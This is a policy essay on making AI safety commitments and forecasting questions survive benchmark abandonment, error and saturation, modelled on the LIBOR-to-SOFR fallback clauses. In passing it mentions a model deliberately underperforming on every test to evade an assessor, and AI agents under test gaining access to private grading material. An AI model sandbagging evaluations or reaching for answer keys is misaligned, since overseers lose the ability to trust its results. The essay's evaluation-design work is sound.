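Finance has already had to replace a benchmark, the London interbank offered rate (LIBOR), that was used in more than $200 trillion of contracts worldwide (Federal Register, 2023). LIBOR was meant to show the interest rate at which large banks could borrow without collateral, and a panel of banks submitted the figures used to calculate it. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks did much less of this borrowing, so the panel had few real transactions to base its figures on. Some panel banks had also manipulated the rate, which the Federal Reserve Board (2022) called "fragile and subject to manipulation".

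In 2017 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervised LIBOR's administrator, announced that the banks had agreed to keep LIBOR going only until the end of 2021. The authority later extended the deadline to June 2023 for the main US dollar rates. Many contracts ran past those dates and had no workable provision for LIBOR ending permanently.

The Alternative Reference Rates Committee, a group of firms convened by the US Federal Reserve, wrote a fallback clause for new contracts. In the version that ARRC (2019) recommended for floating-rate notes, a type of bond, any of three events sets off a replacement:

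- LIBOR's administrator announces that it has stopped or will stop publishing the rate, and nobody will take over.
- A regulator, central bank, court or similar authority announces the same thing.
- The administrator's regulator announces that the rate is "no longer representative".

The third event covers a rate that is still published every day but no longer measures what it should, like a saturated benchmark whose leaderboard still works.

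The clause then lists replacement rates in order, and the bond's issuer must use the first one available. The main replacement was SOFR, the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds. SOFR and LIBOR measure different kinds of borrowing, so the clause adds a spread adjustment to make them more comparable. ARRC (2021) explains that the adjustment was the median difference between the two rates over five years. For three-month LIBOR it was 0.26161 percentage points. A borrower who had paid LIBOR plus 2% would therefore pay

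SOFR + 0.26% + 2%

or 6.26% when the SOFR-based rate was 4%.

The adjustments became fixed on 5 March 2021, when the end dates were announced, although most dollar contracts did not switch until mid-2023. ARRC rejected an adjustment that would vary over time, because calculating it would have required data from the same thin markets that had made LIBOR unreliable.

Existing contracts were harder to fix. For derivatives, the trade association ISDA (2020) published a protocol that a firm could join by signing one letter. Joining amended the firm's covered contracts with every other firm that had joined, without separate negotiations. Other contracts were difficult to change, so some US states passed laws to supply a replacement rate, and Congress passed a national law in March 2022.

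That law, *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR)* in the U.S. Code, treats contracts differently according to their fallback terms. A contract that names a usable replacement keeps it, while one with no fallback gets a SOFR-based rate chosen by the Federal Reserve. The same rate applies if a contract lets someone choose the replacement and that person misses the deadline. The law also cancels any fallback that relies on LIBOR itself or on asking banks for similar figures, since these would fail along with LIBOR. It protects anyone who uses the official replacement from being sued for doing so.

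For some old contracts, the UK regulator, the FCA, also required LIBOR's administrator to publish temporary "synthetic" rates, calculated by a different method. According to the FCA, the last of these appeared on 30 September 2024, more than seven years after the first warning, whereas users of Papers with Code had no warning.

### Why a benchmark score has no fixed spread

LIBOR and SOFR are both annual interest rates, so a lender can add a fraction of a percentage point to SOFR and get a reasonable substitute for LIBOR. Traders can also put a price on the difference. No market sets an exchange rate between scores on different AI tests, and a 10-point difference can mean a large gap in ability on one test and a small one on another.

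The closest equivalent to a spread adjustment is a statistical method from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using models tested on several benchmarks to link them. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

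Suppose a contract sets a threshold of 75% on an old test with D = 1.5 and α = 2, and the replacement test has D = 2.5 and α = 3. A model that scores 75% on the old test has a capability of about 2.05, so it would score about 21% on the new one, which is 54 points lower. A model that scores 90% on the old test would score about 57% on the new one, which is 33 points lower. Subtracting a fixed number of points would therefore convert most thresholds incorrectly.

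The converted threshold also depends on how well the researchers have estimated the new test's difficulty. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. If the true difficulty in the example were 2.3, the equivalent threshold would be 32% instead of 21%. A safety trigger set at 21% would then go off too early, which is the safer mistake, but a forecast converted the same way would resolve "yes" too easily.

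A single scale also doesn't capture differences in what models are good at. The method predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified that were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a contract replaced a coding test with a general index, the change could favour one company's models over another's.

*Messier* (2026) ranked 74 models using a different set of benchmarks from Epoch AI's index and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.84. If abilities are roughly normally distributed, the rankings would still disagree about which model is better for about one pair in six. The paper compared only the order of the models, not the values on the two scales, because the two sets of benchmarks differ. A substitute can therefore often show roughly which models are strongest, but a threshold of 75% would have to be converted separately to the substitute's scale.

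The best solution is to set the substitute's threshold while the original test still works, by running the same models on both. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, sets a useful minimum standard for benchmarks that link old and new ones. Each must have at least ten scores from before 1 July 2024 and ten from after, and the newer models' scores must have a standard deviation of at least 10 points, so that the benchmark still separates those models.

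LIBOR also had a regulator that could declare it unrepresentative and require its administrator to keep publishing it. AI benchmarks have no such regulator, so a contract that depends on a benchmark has to name someone to decide whether it is still representative.

### Clauses for a benchmark-based threshold

The first clause should fix the benchmark's version by identifying an archived copy of the tasks and grader and specifying the harness, tools, number of attempts and budget. METR's template does some of this for its reference scores. For example, it lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet's LiveCodeBench score as 48.8%, with one attempt per problem, on problems dated from April to June 2024. If the score is used to rule out a capability, however, a fixed harness can become too weak as better ones come out. In that case, the tasks and grader should stay fixed, but the evaluator should have to use the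 best harness reasonably available.

Next comes an error band. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a 200-question test with a threshold of 60%, sampling error alone justifies acting at

60% − 1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 54%

A model whose true success rate is 60% would then score below the limit only about 5% of the time. This margin doesn't account for bad graders or weak harnesses, so it should usually be wider. In a forecasting question, a definite answer matters more than caution, so the question should use the published score and specify how to round it.

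A notice clause covers changes to the terms. Under METR's template, a committee must approve any update at least two weeks before the company adopts it, and the company keeps a changelog with links to old versions. But the public sees the change only when it takes effect, so a company could loosen a threshold just before releasing a model that would have reached it. To prevent this, the clause could bar a looser threshold from applying to any model already in testing. It should also require the company to check the benchmark maintainer's changelog before each decision.

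The LIBOR clause is a good model for listing the events that disqualify a benchmark. An AI test could be disqualified if nobody can run the archived version, if an audit finds faults in more than a stated share of the items, if the answers have leaked, or if models known to be harmless now score above the limit. A disqualified test should no longer count as evidence that a model is safe, but safeguards already in place should remain. Otherwise, a company whose model had reached the threshold could drop them by finding fault with the test.

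The substitutes should be listed in a fixed order, each with its own threshold and settings. If the company can choose among them after seeing the results, it will be tempted to pick the one its model does best on. A benchmark clause should also apply to each replacement in turn. The LIBOR clause does this, so the contract won't need rewriting if SOFR ends.

ARRC's clause leaves most decisions to the issuer or its representative, whose decisions are "conclusive and binding absent manifest error". The issuer has a stake in the rate because it pays the interest, but it may choose a replacement only if the four earlier options are unavailable. An AI company deciding whether its own model is dangerous has a bigger conflict of interest and fewer official options to follow. Under METR's template, a committee and an outside organisation make the final decision on what the company can rule out. The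 contract should also specify what happens if those two disagree, for example that the more cautious view applies.

Finally, the decision needs a deadline and a default that applies if nobody meets it. The US law on LIBOR has both. METR's template gives a company four weeks from the start of its capability evaluation to confirm that its security is adequate. If the company can't confirm this by then, it must stop further frontier development until it can.

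### What to assume while there is no valid test

One possible default for a safety threshold is to assume that the model has crossed it. Under METR's template, for example, a developer must add the safeguards or stop development and deployment if it can't find reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

The main argument for this default is that saturation tends to remove a test just as models become capable enough to worry about. If the company could assume that the model was safe, it would benefit from losing the test. Assuming the opposite gives it a reason to pay for a better one. The costs of a mistake are also unequal. Let p be the chance that the model has the capability, L the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and c the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having if

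p × L > c

If the harm is 1,000 times the cost of the safeguards, they are justified whenever the probability p is above 0.1%. An evaluator without a valid test can rarely rule out a probability that small.

One objection is that the default gives power to people who don't answer to the company or the public. A maintainer could force restrictions on every developer by withdrawing a test, and a competitor could try to discredit one. The default is also hardest on small developers, who may not be able to afford a replacement test even for a model that is obviously weak. If false alarms are frequent, companies may rewrite their policies. And if a company expects to apply the safeguards whatever the result, it has less reason to test.

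The severity of the required action matters too. A halt to all development would be far more disruptive than extra filters on biology questions, and harder to reverse. If the harm prevented were only ten times the harm caused by a halt, p would have to exceed 10% to justify it.

On balance, assuming that the model has crossed the threshold is the right default for safeguards that a company can later remove. This assumption should take effect after a short deadline, and should not apply to a model that is clearly weaker than one that a valid test has already shown to be below the threshold. Where crossing the threshold would require a long halt in development, a temporary pause with an independent review is easier to defend than an automatic, indefinite stop.

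A forecast needs a different default, because a leaderboard's disappearance is not evidence of whether a model reached a score. Some of Polymarket's contracts resolve to "no" if Arena disappears, so their prices understate the chance that a model will reach the score. If the platform instead annuls the question when the leaderboard closes before a model reaches the score, the forecast is again about AI progress, provided that closure is unrelated to that progress. If maintainers tend to close tests that models are about to pass, annulment will remove some cases that would soon have resolved to "yes".

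### How much protection backup benchmarks give

Suppose that each benchmark has a 15% chance of being lost in any year, whether through closure, leaks or saturation. This figure is only an illustration. The chance that one benchmark survives three years is

0.85³ ≈ 61%

With three independent benchmarks, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − 0.61)³ ≈ 94%

and the chance that at least two survive is

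3 × 0.61² × 0.39 + 0.61³ ≈ 67%

The contract's durability therefore depends on how it uses the benchmarks. An ordered list of substitutes works 94% of the time, because only one benchmark has to survive. A rule that needs two valid results out of three is barely more durable than a single test. METR's template requires a model to score below the limit on every listed benchmark. This is a cautious way to judge a model, but the chance that all three tests survive is only 23%, so a company with such a rule needs substitutes for each test.

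If benchmarks become unusable faster, requiring results from two of three can be worse than relying on one. With a 50% chance of loss each year, a single benchmark has a 12.5% chance of lasting three years, while at least two of three have only a 4% chance. The chance that at least one of the three survives falls to 33%, so the drafter should plan to replace the whole list within three years.

These calculations assume that the losses are independent. Suppose instead that one maintainer runs all three tests and has a 5% chance each year of closing, which would end all three. Suppose also that other risks bring each test's total chance of loss to the same 15%.

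| Cause of loss | At least one of three survives | At least two of three survive |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each test | 94% | 67% |
| Partly shared, through one maintainer | 84% | 69% |
| Entirely shared | 61% | 61% |

In the last case, three benchmarks are no better than one. The chance that at least two survive rises slightly in the middle row because shared risks make the benchmarks more likely to survive or fail together.

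Shared source data causes the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of tasks from the original SWE-bench, so a leaked solution can spoil both. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) proposes accounting for overlap in combined scores by giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. A drafter could use this method to find substitutes that are too alike, but should also check where the tasks came from, because tests with different descriptions can still share material.

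Benchmarks often saturate together even when their maintainers and data are separate, because one strong new model can pass several at once. The later substitutes should therefore be harder than the first, and at least one should be a different kind of evidence. For biological weapons, METR suggests in its template an experiment in which people without technical expertise try safe tasks that need similar skills, some with the model's help and some without. Such an experiment is slow and expensive, but it has no answer key that could leak.

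### A safety threshold, before and after

The following commitment is an invented example for a developer whose models are well behind the frontier. ProtocolQA is the set of questions about laboratory protocols in FutureHouse's LAB-Bench.

> We will add enhanced safeguards before releasing any model that scores 57% or more on ProtocolQA.

ProtocolQA has multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and a model may score differently on each. The commitment specifies neither the version nor the number of attempts. A better draft would be:

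> 1. We will add enhanced safeguards before releasing any model that could meaningfully help a person without technical training to make a biological weapon.
> 2. We will treat a model as lacking this capability only if it scores below 57% minus the error margin in Annex A on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA archived on 1 December 2026. The model's answer to each question is its most common answer in 32 attempts. The evaluator must use the best available harness and switch off the model's refusals.
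> 3. The independent assessor may find that a model has the capability on other evidence, whatever its score.
> 4. The assessor must disqualify the test if nobody can run the archived copy, if more than 10% of a random sample of items are faulty, if the model has trained on the answers, or if a model known to lack the capability scores 57% or more.
> 5. If the assessor disqualifies the test, we will use BioLP-Bench with a limit of 20% and one attempt per question, and then a controlled trial with novices. Clauses 2 to 4 apply to each substitute, with the limits and settings in Annex A.
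> 6. The assessor must decide within 30 days of the start of testing. We will not release the model without the enhanced safeguards until the assessor finds that it lacks the capability.
> 7. We will publish any change to these terms 30 days in advance. A change that loosens them will not apply to a model already in testing.

The two limits come from METR's template, which reports that GPT-4o scored 57.4% on ProtocolQA and 20% on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Human experts scored 79% and 38.4%. One model's scores are weak evidence of how the two tests compare, so a real developer should run several more models on both before fixing the limits.

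| Failure | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | No rule if the test is unavailable | Archived copy, then two substitutes, with safeguards in the meantime |
| Error | A faulty answer key can hide a dangerous model | Audit, error margin and the assessor's other evidence |
| Contamination | Can trigger unnecessary safeguards | The assessor moves to the next test |
| Silent change | The company can choose the easier version to stay below | Fixed tasks, grader and number of attempts |
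| Saturation | Every new model reaches the limit, and the company may drop it | A high score from a harmless model disqualifies the test |

The second draft still depends on an honest and competent assessor. It would also fail if a model deliberately underperformed on every test and the assessor didn't notice. It can't stop the company from abandoning the policy, but the company would have to give 30 days' public notice, and the old terms would still apply to any model already in testing.

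### A forecasting question, before and after

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, report that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. They also had an expert check 100 questions written by their AI system. Three needed annulling, one because a US government shutdown had interrupted the data source and two because the permitted sources didn't publish the required figure. Three cases are too few to show how common each problem is, but the second is easy to prevent by looking for the figure in the permitted sources before the question opens.

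The next question is also invented:

> Will an AI model score 90% on OSWorld by the end of 2027?

People have used the name "OSWorld" for several versions of the test, and the question does not specify who must publish the score. A clearer version would be:

> Will any AI system score at least 90.0% on OSWorld 2.0, using the full set of tasks and graders archived on 1 December 2026, by 31 December 2027? The system gets one attempt at each task, with any tools and any number of steps. Tasks that fail to run count as failures, and scores are not rounded up. The source is the maintainers' results page or, if that is unavailable for 30 days in a row, any published test by an evaluator independent of the system's developer. A score on changed tasks or graders counts only if the maintainers have tested at least ten systems on both versions and no system's two scores differ by more than one point.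 The question resolves "yes" if a qualifying score appears by the deadline and the source has not withdrawn it or corrected it to below 90.0% by 15 January 2028. If neither source has published any qualifying test from the second half of 2027, and no earlier score reached 90.0%, the question is annulled. Otherwise it resolves "no". A named administrator settles any dispute by 31 January 2028.

This version handles abandonment much better than the first, because forecasters know in advance which source comes next and when the platform will annul the question. It also handles most silent changes, but tasks that depend on outside websites can still change even with an archived copy, so the author should check for them.

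The new wording does little about errors in the test. If more than 10% of the tasks are impossible to pass fairly, even a perfect system would score below 90%, so the author should look for an audit before choosing that number. Contaminated scores also count unless the source withdraws them. That is acceptable for a question about a published score, but anyone who quotes the forecast as a prediction about ability should allow for contamination.

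Saturation is less of a problem for this forecast than for a safety threshold, because the question is answered once a system reaches 90%. A forecaster who wants to follow later progress can write a new question about a harder test, ideally while the best systems still score differently on OSWorld 2.0, so that the two tests can be compared.

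## Institutions that could keep benchmarks dependable

A law or safety commitment can specify what happens when a benchmark fails, but someone still has to notice the failure, announce it and produce a replacement. For most benchmarks, that job falls to the maintainer, who may have run out of money or moved on to other work. Several institutions have taken over parts of the job or proposed to do so.

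### A procedure for retiring benchmarks

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, proposed a procedure for deprecation, the formal retirement of a benchmark with notice and reasons. They list seven grounds for it:

- saturation;
- contamination;
- statistical bias, as when one answer is so common that a model can score well by always giving it;
- a high rate of errors in the answer key;
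- an obsolete task;
- assumptions that no longer hold, for instance that finding one fact in a long document resembles real uses that require several;
- "semantic drift", in which the meaning of a task or its labels changes over time.

An audit of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, found mistakes in 57% of the virology questions it analysed, but in only 6.49% of questions across the whole test. A low overall error rate can therefore hide a section that is too flawed to use for judging biological risk.

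San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical limits and compare their criteria to case law, in which precedents build up over time. This approach suits a field with many kinds of test, but a maintainer and a regulator could disagree about whether a 10% error rate is too high. Anyone who attaches a commitment to a benchmark still needs to set their own limit in the fallback clause.

A benchmark's retirement can be partial or full. In a partial retirement, the maintainer fixes or removes the bad items and releases a new version, which may be enough if questions have leaked or the answers are unbalanced. In a full retirement, evaluators stop using the benchmark for current and future models, though researchers and legal investigators may still get access. Full retirement is usually needed when the task is obsolete or the benchmark rests on a false assumption.

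The procedure is to assess the benchmark, publish a report and notify users. The maintainer, a government agency, an industry panel or a public-interest group can carry it out. Allowing others besides the maintainer to do so matters most for abandoned benchmarks. In one invented scenario, a university group has lost its funding and doesn't reply to a safety institute's request, so the institute retires the group's benchmark itself. In another, the institute urgently retires the benchmark without asking first, and the group appeals and returns with a better version. An appeals process would need at least a contact person, a timetable and the option of partial retirement.

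San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of retired tests for safety-critical abilities. Each entry would give the affected version, the reasons, the timetable, any alternatives, and advice on how to interpret past results. Developers would then have to update their model cards by a deadline. Under the EU's code of practice, an entry could also require a company to update its report on a released model. No regulator appears to have adopted the proposal, and the AI Office's small evaluation unit would have trouble reviewing every test that companies use.

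Retirement also doesn't help much if the replacement is faulty. San Joaquin and colleagues drafted a sample notice that partially retires the original SWE-bench from November 2025 and recommends SWE-bench Verified instead. Three months after that date, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of its faults, and the replacement OpenAI suggested, SWE-Bench Pro, turned out to be worse. A retirement notice should therefore list who audited the replacement and when, and it should be possible to retire a benchmark without recommending a replacement.

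### CAISI's guidance on running benchmarks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement agency. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released draft guidelines, NIST AI 800-2, and NIST invited comments until 31 March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In August, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad et al., 2026) still described the guidelines as a draft. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its second name change since mid-2025.

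The guidance is voluntary, so no one has to document anything. Its three parts cover choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

A group of ten governments and government bodies, including the US, the UK and the EU, built on the draft in International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first guidance of this kind. It advises outside evaluators to record:

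- why they are running the evaluation, what ability they mean to measure and what they have left out;
- what each candidate benchmark claims to measure, and how well its construction and past use support the claim;
- whether it tests the ability directly, tests something related, or predicts a real-world outcome;
- every change to the prompts or scoring while they develop the test, with the reason and the effect on the results.

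Evaluators should also check for saturation and contamination, and compare an automatic grader's decisions with human judgements on a representative sample.

In this document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators should always score models' outputs in the same way, but need not always use the same prompts and settings. If the aim is to find out the most that each model can do, a prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about that model. Distinguishing scoring from prompts and settings in this way would have helped in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3. The network leaves tests of AI agents mainly to other guidance, including NIST's draft, and does not cover how to interpret results.

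Records like these make silent changes and some errors easier to find, and they mostly take staff time. But a well-documented evaluation can use a bad test, and nobody has to check voluntary records. The list of things to record also keeps growing. Encarnación and colleagues put 401 questions from two benchmarks on safety and bias to the same OpenAI model through the ChatGPT website and the interface that programmers use. They ran each question three times by each route, with web search on and off. Accuracy differed by two or three points between the routes, and search lowered it by up to 8 points. Repeated runs gave inconsistent answers on up to 21% of questions. Most evaluators test through the programmers' interface, though most of the public uses the website.

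CAISSI is working on uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people do a task and could replace saturated question sets as evidence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft about these studies until 22 February 2027.

### Testing bodies that outlast their tests

Some organisations have kept tests going for decades. NIST has long evaluated technologies such as biometrics and information retrieval, and has tested face recognition software since 2000. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developers never see, including visa photos and police mugshots. It publishes the results under the developers' names. In 2019 it reported that many of the 189 algorithms it had tested made false matches more often for some demographic groups than for others.

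The scoring rule also helps the test stay useful as the software improves. NIST fixes the rate at which the software wrongly matches two different people, for example at one in a million, and measures how often it then fails to match two photos of the same person. To make the test harder, NIST can lower the allowed rate of wrong matches or use harder photos. The answer key stays simple because two photos either show the same person or don't. A test of whether a model could help make a weapon has no such simple key, so a testing body would have to keep paying experts to write and check new questions.

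Federal agencies that use face recognition have helped pay for the tests. They want to know which products perform well, so they have a reason to keep the tests trustworthy. But a test that depends on public money can end when a government changes its priorities.

In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a similar arrangement for AI more broadly, called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside organisations supply private datasets, developers volunteer models, and NIST hosts the tests. NIST also plans a public leaderboard that includes measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes it will eventually have hundreds. The first tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so none of them could support a rule-out for weapons or loss of control. In its *FAQs*, NIST also warns against expecting results on so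 few tasks to carry over to new ones.

MLCommons offers a model with less government involvement. It is a nonprofit consortium funded largely by its members, which include Google and Nvidia. Its MLPerf tests, which began in 2018, measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons publishes the results in numbered rounds and replaces old tasks with new ones. Companies that submit results review one another's before publication. For AILuminate, its test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, it publishes a practice set and keeps the official prompts private.

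When competing companies run a benchmark together, they have a strong reason to catch each other's mistakes, and their membership fees are a steadier source of funding than a research grant. But the companies being tested also help write the rules. Peer review among competitors works best when one company's gain is another's loss, as in a contest over speed. If every member would prefer an easier safety test, none has much reason to object to one.

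### Secret questions and open procedures

Secret questions resist contamination, but outsiders can't check them for errors. Esposito and Zhang argue that a maintainer should keep its current questions private and publish its procedures, including who wrote the questions, how it tests for leaks and whether the benchmark is saturated. In simplified form, their model is

B′ = (1 − δ) × B + A

where B is a benchmark's validity now, B′ is its validity in the next period, δ is the share lost as models improve and questions leak, and A is the validity that new questions add. Publishing live questions raises δ. Publishing procedures raises A, because it makes the maintainer more accountable. Suppose validity starts at 100, new questions add 20, and 30% of the old validity wears away. The result is 90. If publishing the questions doubles the loss to 60%, it is 60.

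Esposito and Zhang assumed these effects and did not measure them. Their model also leaves out an important benefit of public questions, which is that outsiders can find faults in them. Outside audits of SWE-Bench Pro were possible because its tasks were public. If the tasks had been private, users might still be relying on them.

Test questions are also harder to keep secret for frontier models than for face recognition. NIST can run a developer's face recognition software on its own machines, but the companies with the strongest AI models rarely hand them over. An evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where they stay private only if the developer keeps its promises. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analysing data without seeing it. Such methods might eventually let an evaluator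 test a model without either side revealing its secrets. The models are also a risk to secrecy, as OpenAI found when agents under test gained access to private grading material.

A maintainer that keeps its questions secret can still recover some of the benefits of openness. It can let independent experts audit a random sample of questions under a confidentiality agreement, and it can publish questions when it retires them. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret file, a short code calculated from the file that would come out differently if anyone altered it. Once the questions are public, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the maintainer hasn't changed the questions since publishing it.

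Replacing retired questions is expensive. Suppose a maintainer has 1,000 questions, retires a fifth each year, and needs 20 hours of expert work at $150 an hour for each replacement. The annual cost is

200 × 20 × $150 = $600,000

These figures are invented, but the cost per question is likely to rise as models improve. Esposito and Zhang found that the pay premium on micro1's platform was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. For a safety threshold, the expense is easier to justify than trusting questions that every developer may have trained on.

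### Evaluators inside the companies

Another approach is to let outsiders examine a company's evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
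| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | The assessors publish independently |
| The company's powers | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI works with more organisations, so what one evaluator misses matters less, but each sees only what falls within its scope. METR works with both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect judgements about both.

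A developer's right to redact an evaluator's report may matter more than the evaluator's right to publish it. For example, METR could publish its conclusion about AI's effect on Anthropic's research, but not most of its best evidence. Delaying publication can also do harm, because a warning that comes after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an evaluator that wants to keep its access may find it hard to refuse.

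Embedded evaluators help most when public tests are saturated. They can check how a company uses its models, which test results it left out, and whether it changed a grader. They can also find problems that no benchmark covers. Embedding them requires the company to protect its secrets and takes time that a small group of evaluators could otherwise spend building tests.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners are backed by a regulator's legal powers, whereas AI companies grant access voluntarily and could presumably end it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a further problem, which is how to make the results useful. Each evaluator could partly solve this by publishing what it asked to see, what the company refused, how many passages the company redacted and why, and how long publication was delayed.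 Readers still couldn't check the secret evidence, but they would know how much was missing.

### Notices, archives, successors and a register

Several cheaper safeguards would help even if no new testing body is set up. Parts of each already exist.

| Safeguard | Main failure addressed | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change notices | Silent change | Voluntary changelogs, such as Arena's | A duty to publish them |
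| Archived releases | Abandonment and silent change | Copies of some closed leaderboards | An archive plan for every important test |
| Successor maintainers | Abandonment | Volunteers who step in after a closure | A successor named in advance |
| Register of commitments | Users who don't hear about failures | Catalogues of benchmarks | A list of the decisions that rely on each one |

A mandatory notice could be a few sentences long. But if the law required one from every maintainer, a volunteer might close a benchmark rather than risk a penalty. The duty would be fairer if it applied only to maintainers that sell evaluations or receive public money. A maintainer should also be able to fix a leak or a broken grader immediately, provided it announces the fix the same day. A long wait would leave companies using a safety test that the maintainer knows is faulty.

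San Joaquin and colleagues recommend that maintainers plan an archive when they create a benchmark and give each version a digital object identifier, the permanent reference journals use for articles. Public questions cost almost nothing to store, but the archive of a test that runs software must also include its containers. Private questions could go to a trustee who would release them to a successor if the maintainer closed, although each extra copy increases the risk of a leak.

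An organization that agrees to take over a benchmark will need permission to use its name, access to any private questions, and money. The maintainer should choose this successor while the benchmark is still running, because after a sudden closure the only organization willing to take over may be a company whose own models are scored on it.

No public register appears to show which commitments rely on which benchmarks. Solanke catalogues benchmarks and proposes a related registry of metrics, because labels such as "accuracy" and "safety score" can refer to different calculations. A register of commitments would work in the other direction. Someone who found an error in FutureHouse's answer key, for example, could look up every company decision that used the test and alert the people responsible. Each entry would need:

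- the policy, law, contract or forecast, with its date;
- the benchmark's version, harness and grader;
- the threshold, and what happens when a model reaches it;
- the fallback, and someone to contact.

Outsiders could build a first version of the register from companies' frameworks and system cards without new legislation. Few companies publish frameworks, so this would be manageable. Keeping the register current would be harder, and an outdated one could give users false confidence. Companies might also respond by naming fewer tests. A regulator could prevent this by requiring them to list every test that affected a release decision, including tests left out of their frameworks.

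### Who pays and who is in control

This work needs funding that doesn't depend on favorable scores. Sarma and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to fund independent evaluation. They suggest benchmarks with new questions every month, tests that generate tasks as they run, and held-out question sets with strict access controls.

Pooling contributions would reduce the underinvestment that Esposito and Zhang describe, because it would raise α, the investor's share of the benefit. If ten users each get 5% of a benchmark's value, investing together raises α from 0.05 to 0.5. The cost could be small for large developers. Ten companies with annual revenue of $500 million, the level at which California's heaviest duties begin, could raise $10 million a year by each paying $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue. Such a fund is only a proposal. Companies could stop donating after a bad result,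 so a compulsory fee set several years ahead would work better than yearly donations.

A central body with steady funding could still be captured by the companies it tests. Esposito and Zhang write the weight of a test item as

ω = ω₀ + λ × ℓ × a

where ω₀ is its weight without outside influence, λ is how open the maintainer is to influence, ℓ is a company's lobbying effort, and a is whether the item favours that company. The company doesn't need to alter a single score. Suppose company A scores 80% on coding questions and 60% on biology questions, and company B scores the reverse. With equal weights, both get 70%. If A persuades the maintainer to make the test 60% coding, A gets 72% and B gets 68%.

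Governments have interests too. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tasks the centre with evaluating risks to national security, and also with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies abroad. A March presentation by NIST (2026) says the centre's tasks include work this field badly needs, which is to "build, maintain, and update as necessary" evaluations related to national security. The same list includes checking Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points and removing references to misinformation from NIST's guidance on AI risk. A foreign regulator would therefore have reason to want a second source, although none of this shows that the centre's measurements are wrong.

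Commercial partners add another possible conflict of interest. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale AI, in which Meta has a large stake, made the test.

CAISI did not plan to publish the comments it received on its benchmark draft, so the public can easily read only those that commenters released themselves. Princeton University, for example, released its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), in which it offered research on the reliability of AI agents. The Box Commons released its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), in which it asked CAISI to address evaluations used for certification. Publishing every comment would make it easier to see whether a developer had asked for a rule that favoured its own models.

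Sarma and colleagues recommend spreading a related task, checking forecasting models, across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships. The same arrangement would protect benchmarks better than a single official body would, though it would duplicate some work. A common archive and register could still be run centrally, because others can easily see and correct their errors.

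The other main objection to official tests is that developers will train for them. Developers will try to raise their scores if high scores win customers, but they may try to lower them if high scores trigger expensive safeguards, for instance by removing from a model only the knowledge the test covers and leaving related dangers in place. Fresh secret questions help in both cases, but only if the test also varies the kind of task, since a developer can train for a familiar format without seeing any questions.

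ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon, a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own needs instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. A developer would find it hard to train for hundreds of different assessments, but their results would also be hard to compare. Regulators would therefore still need some common tests. They could use the custom ones to check whether models that do well on the common tests also do well elsewhere.
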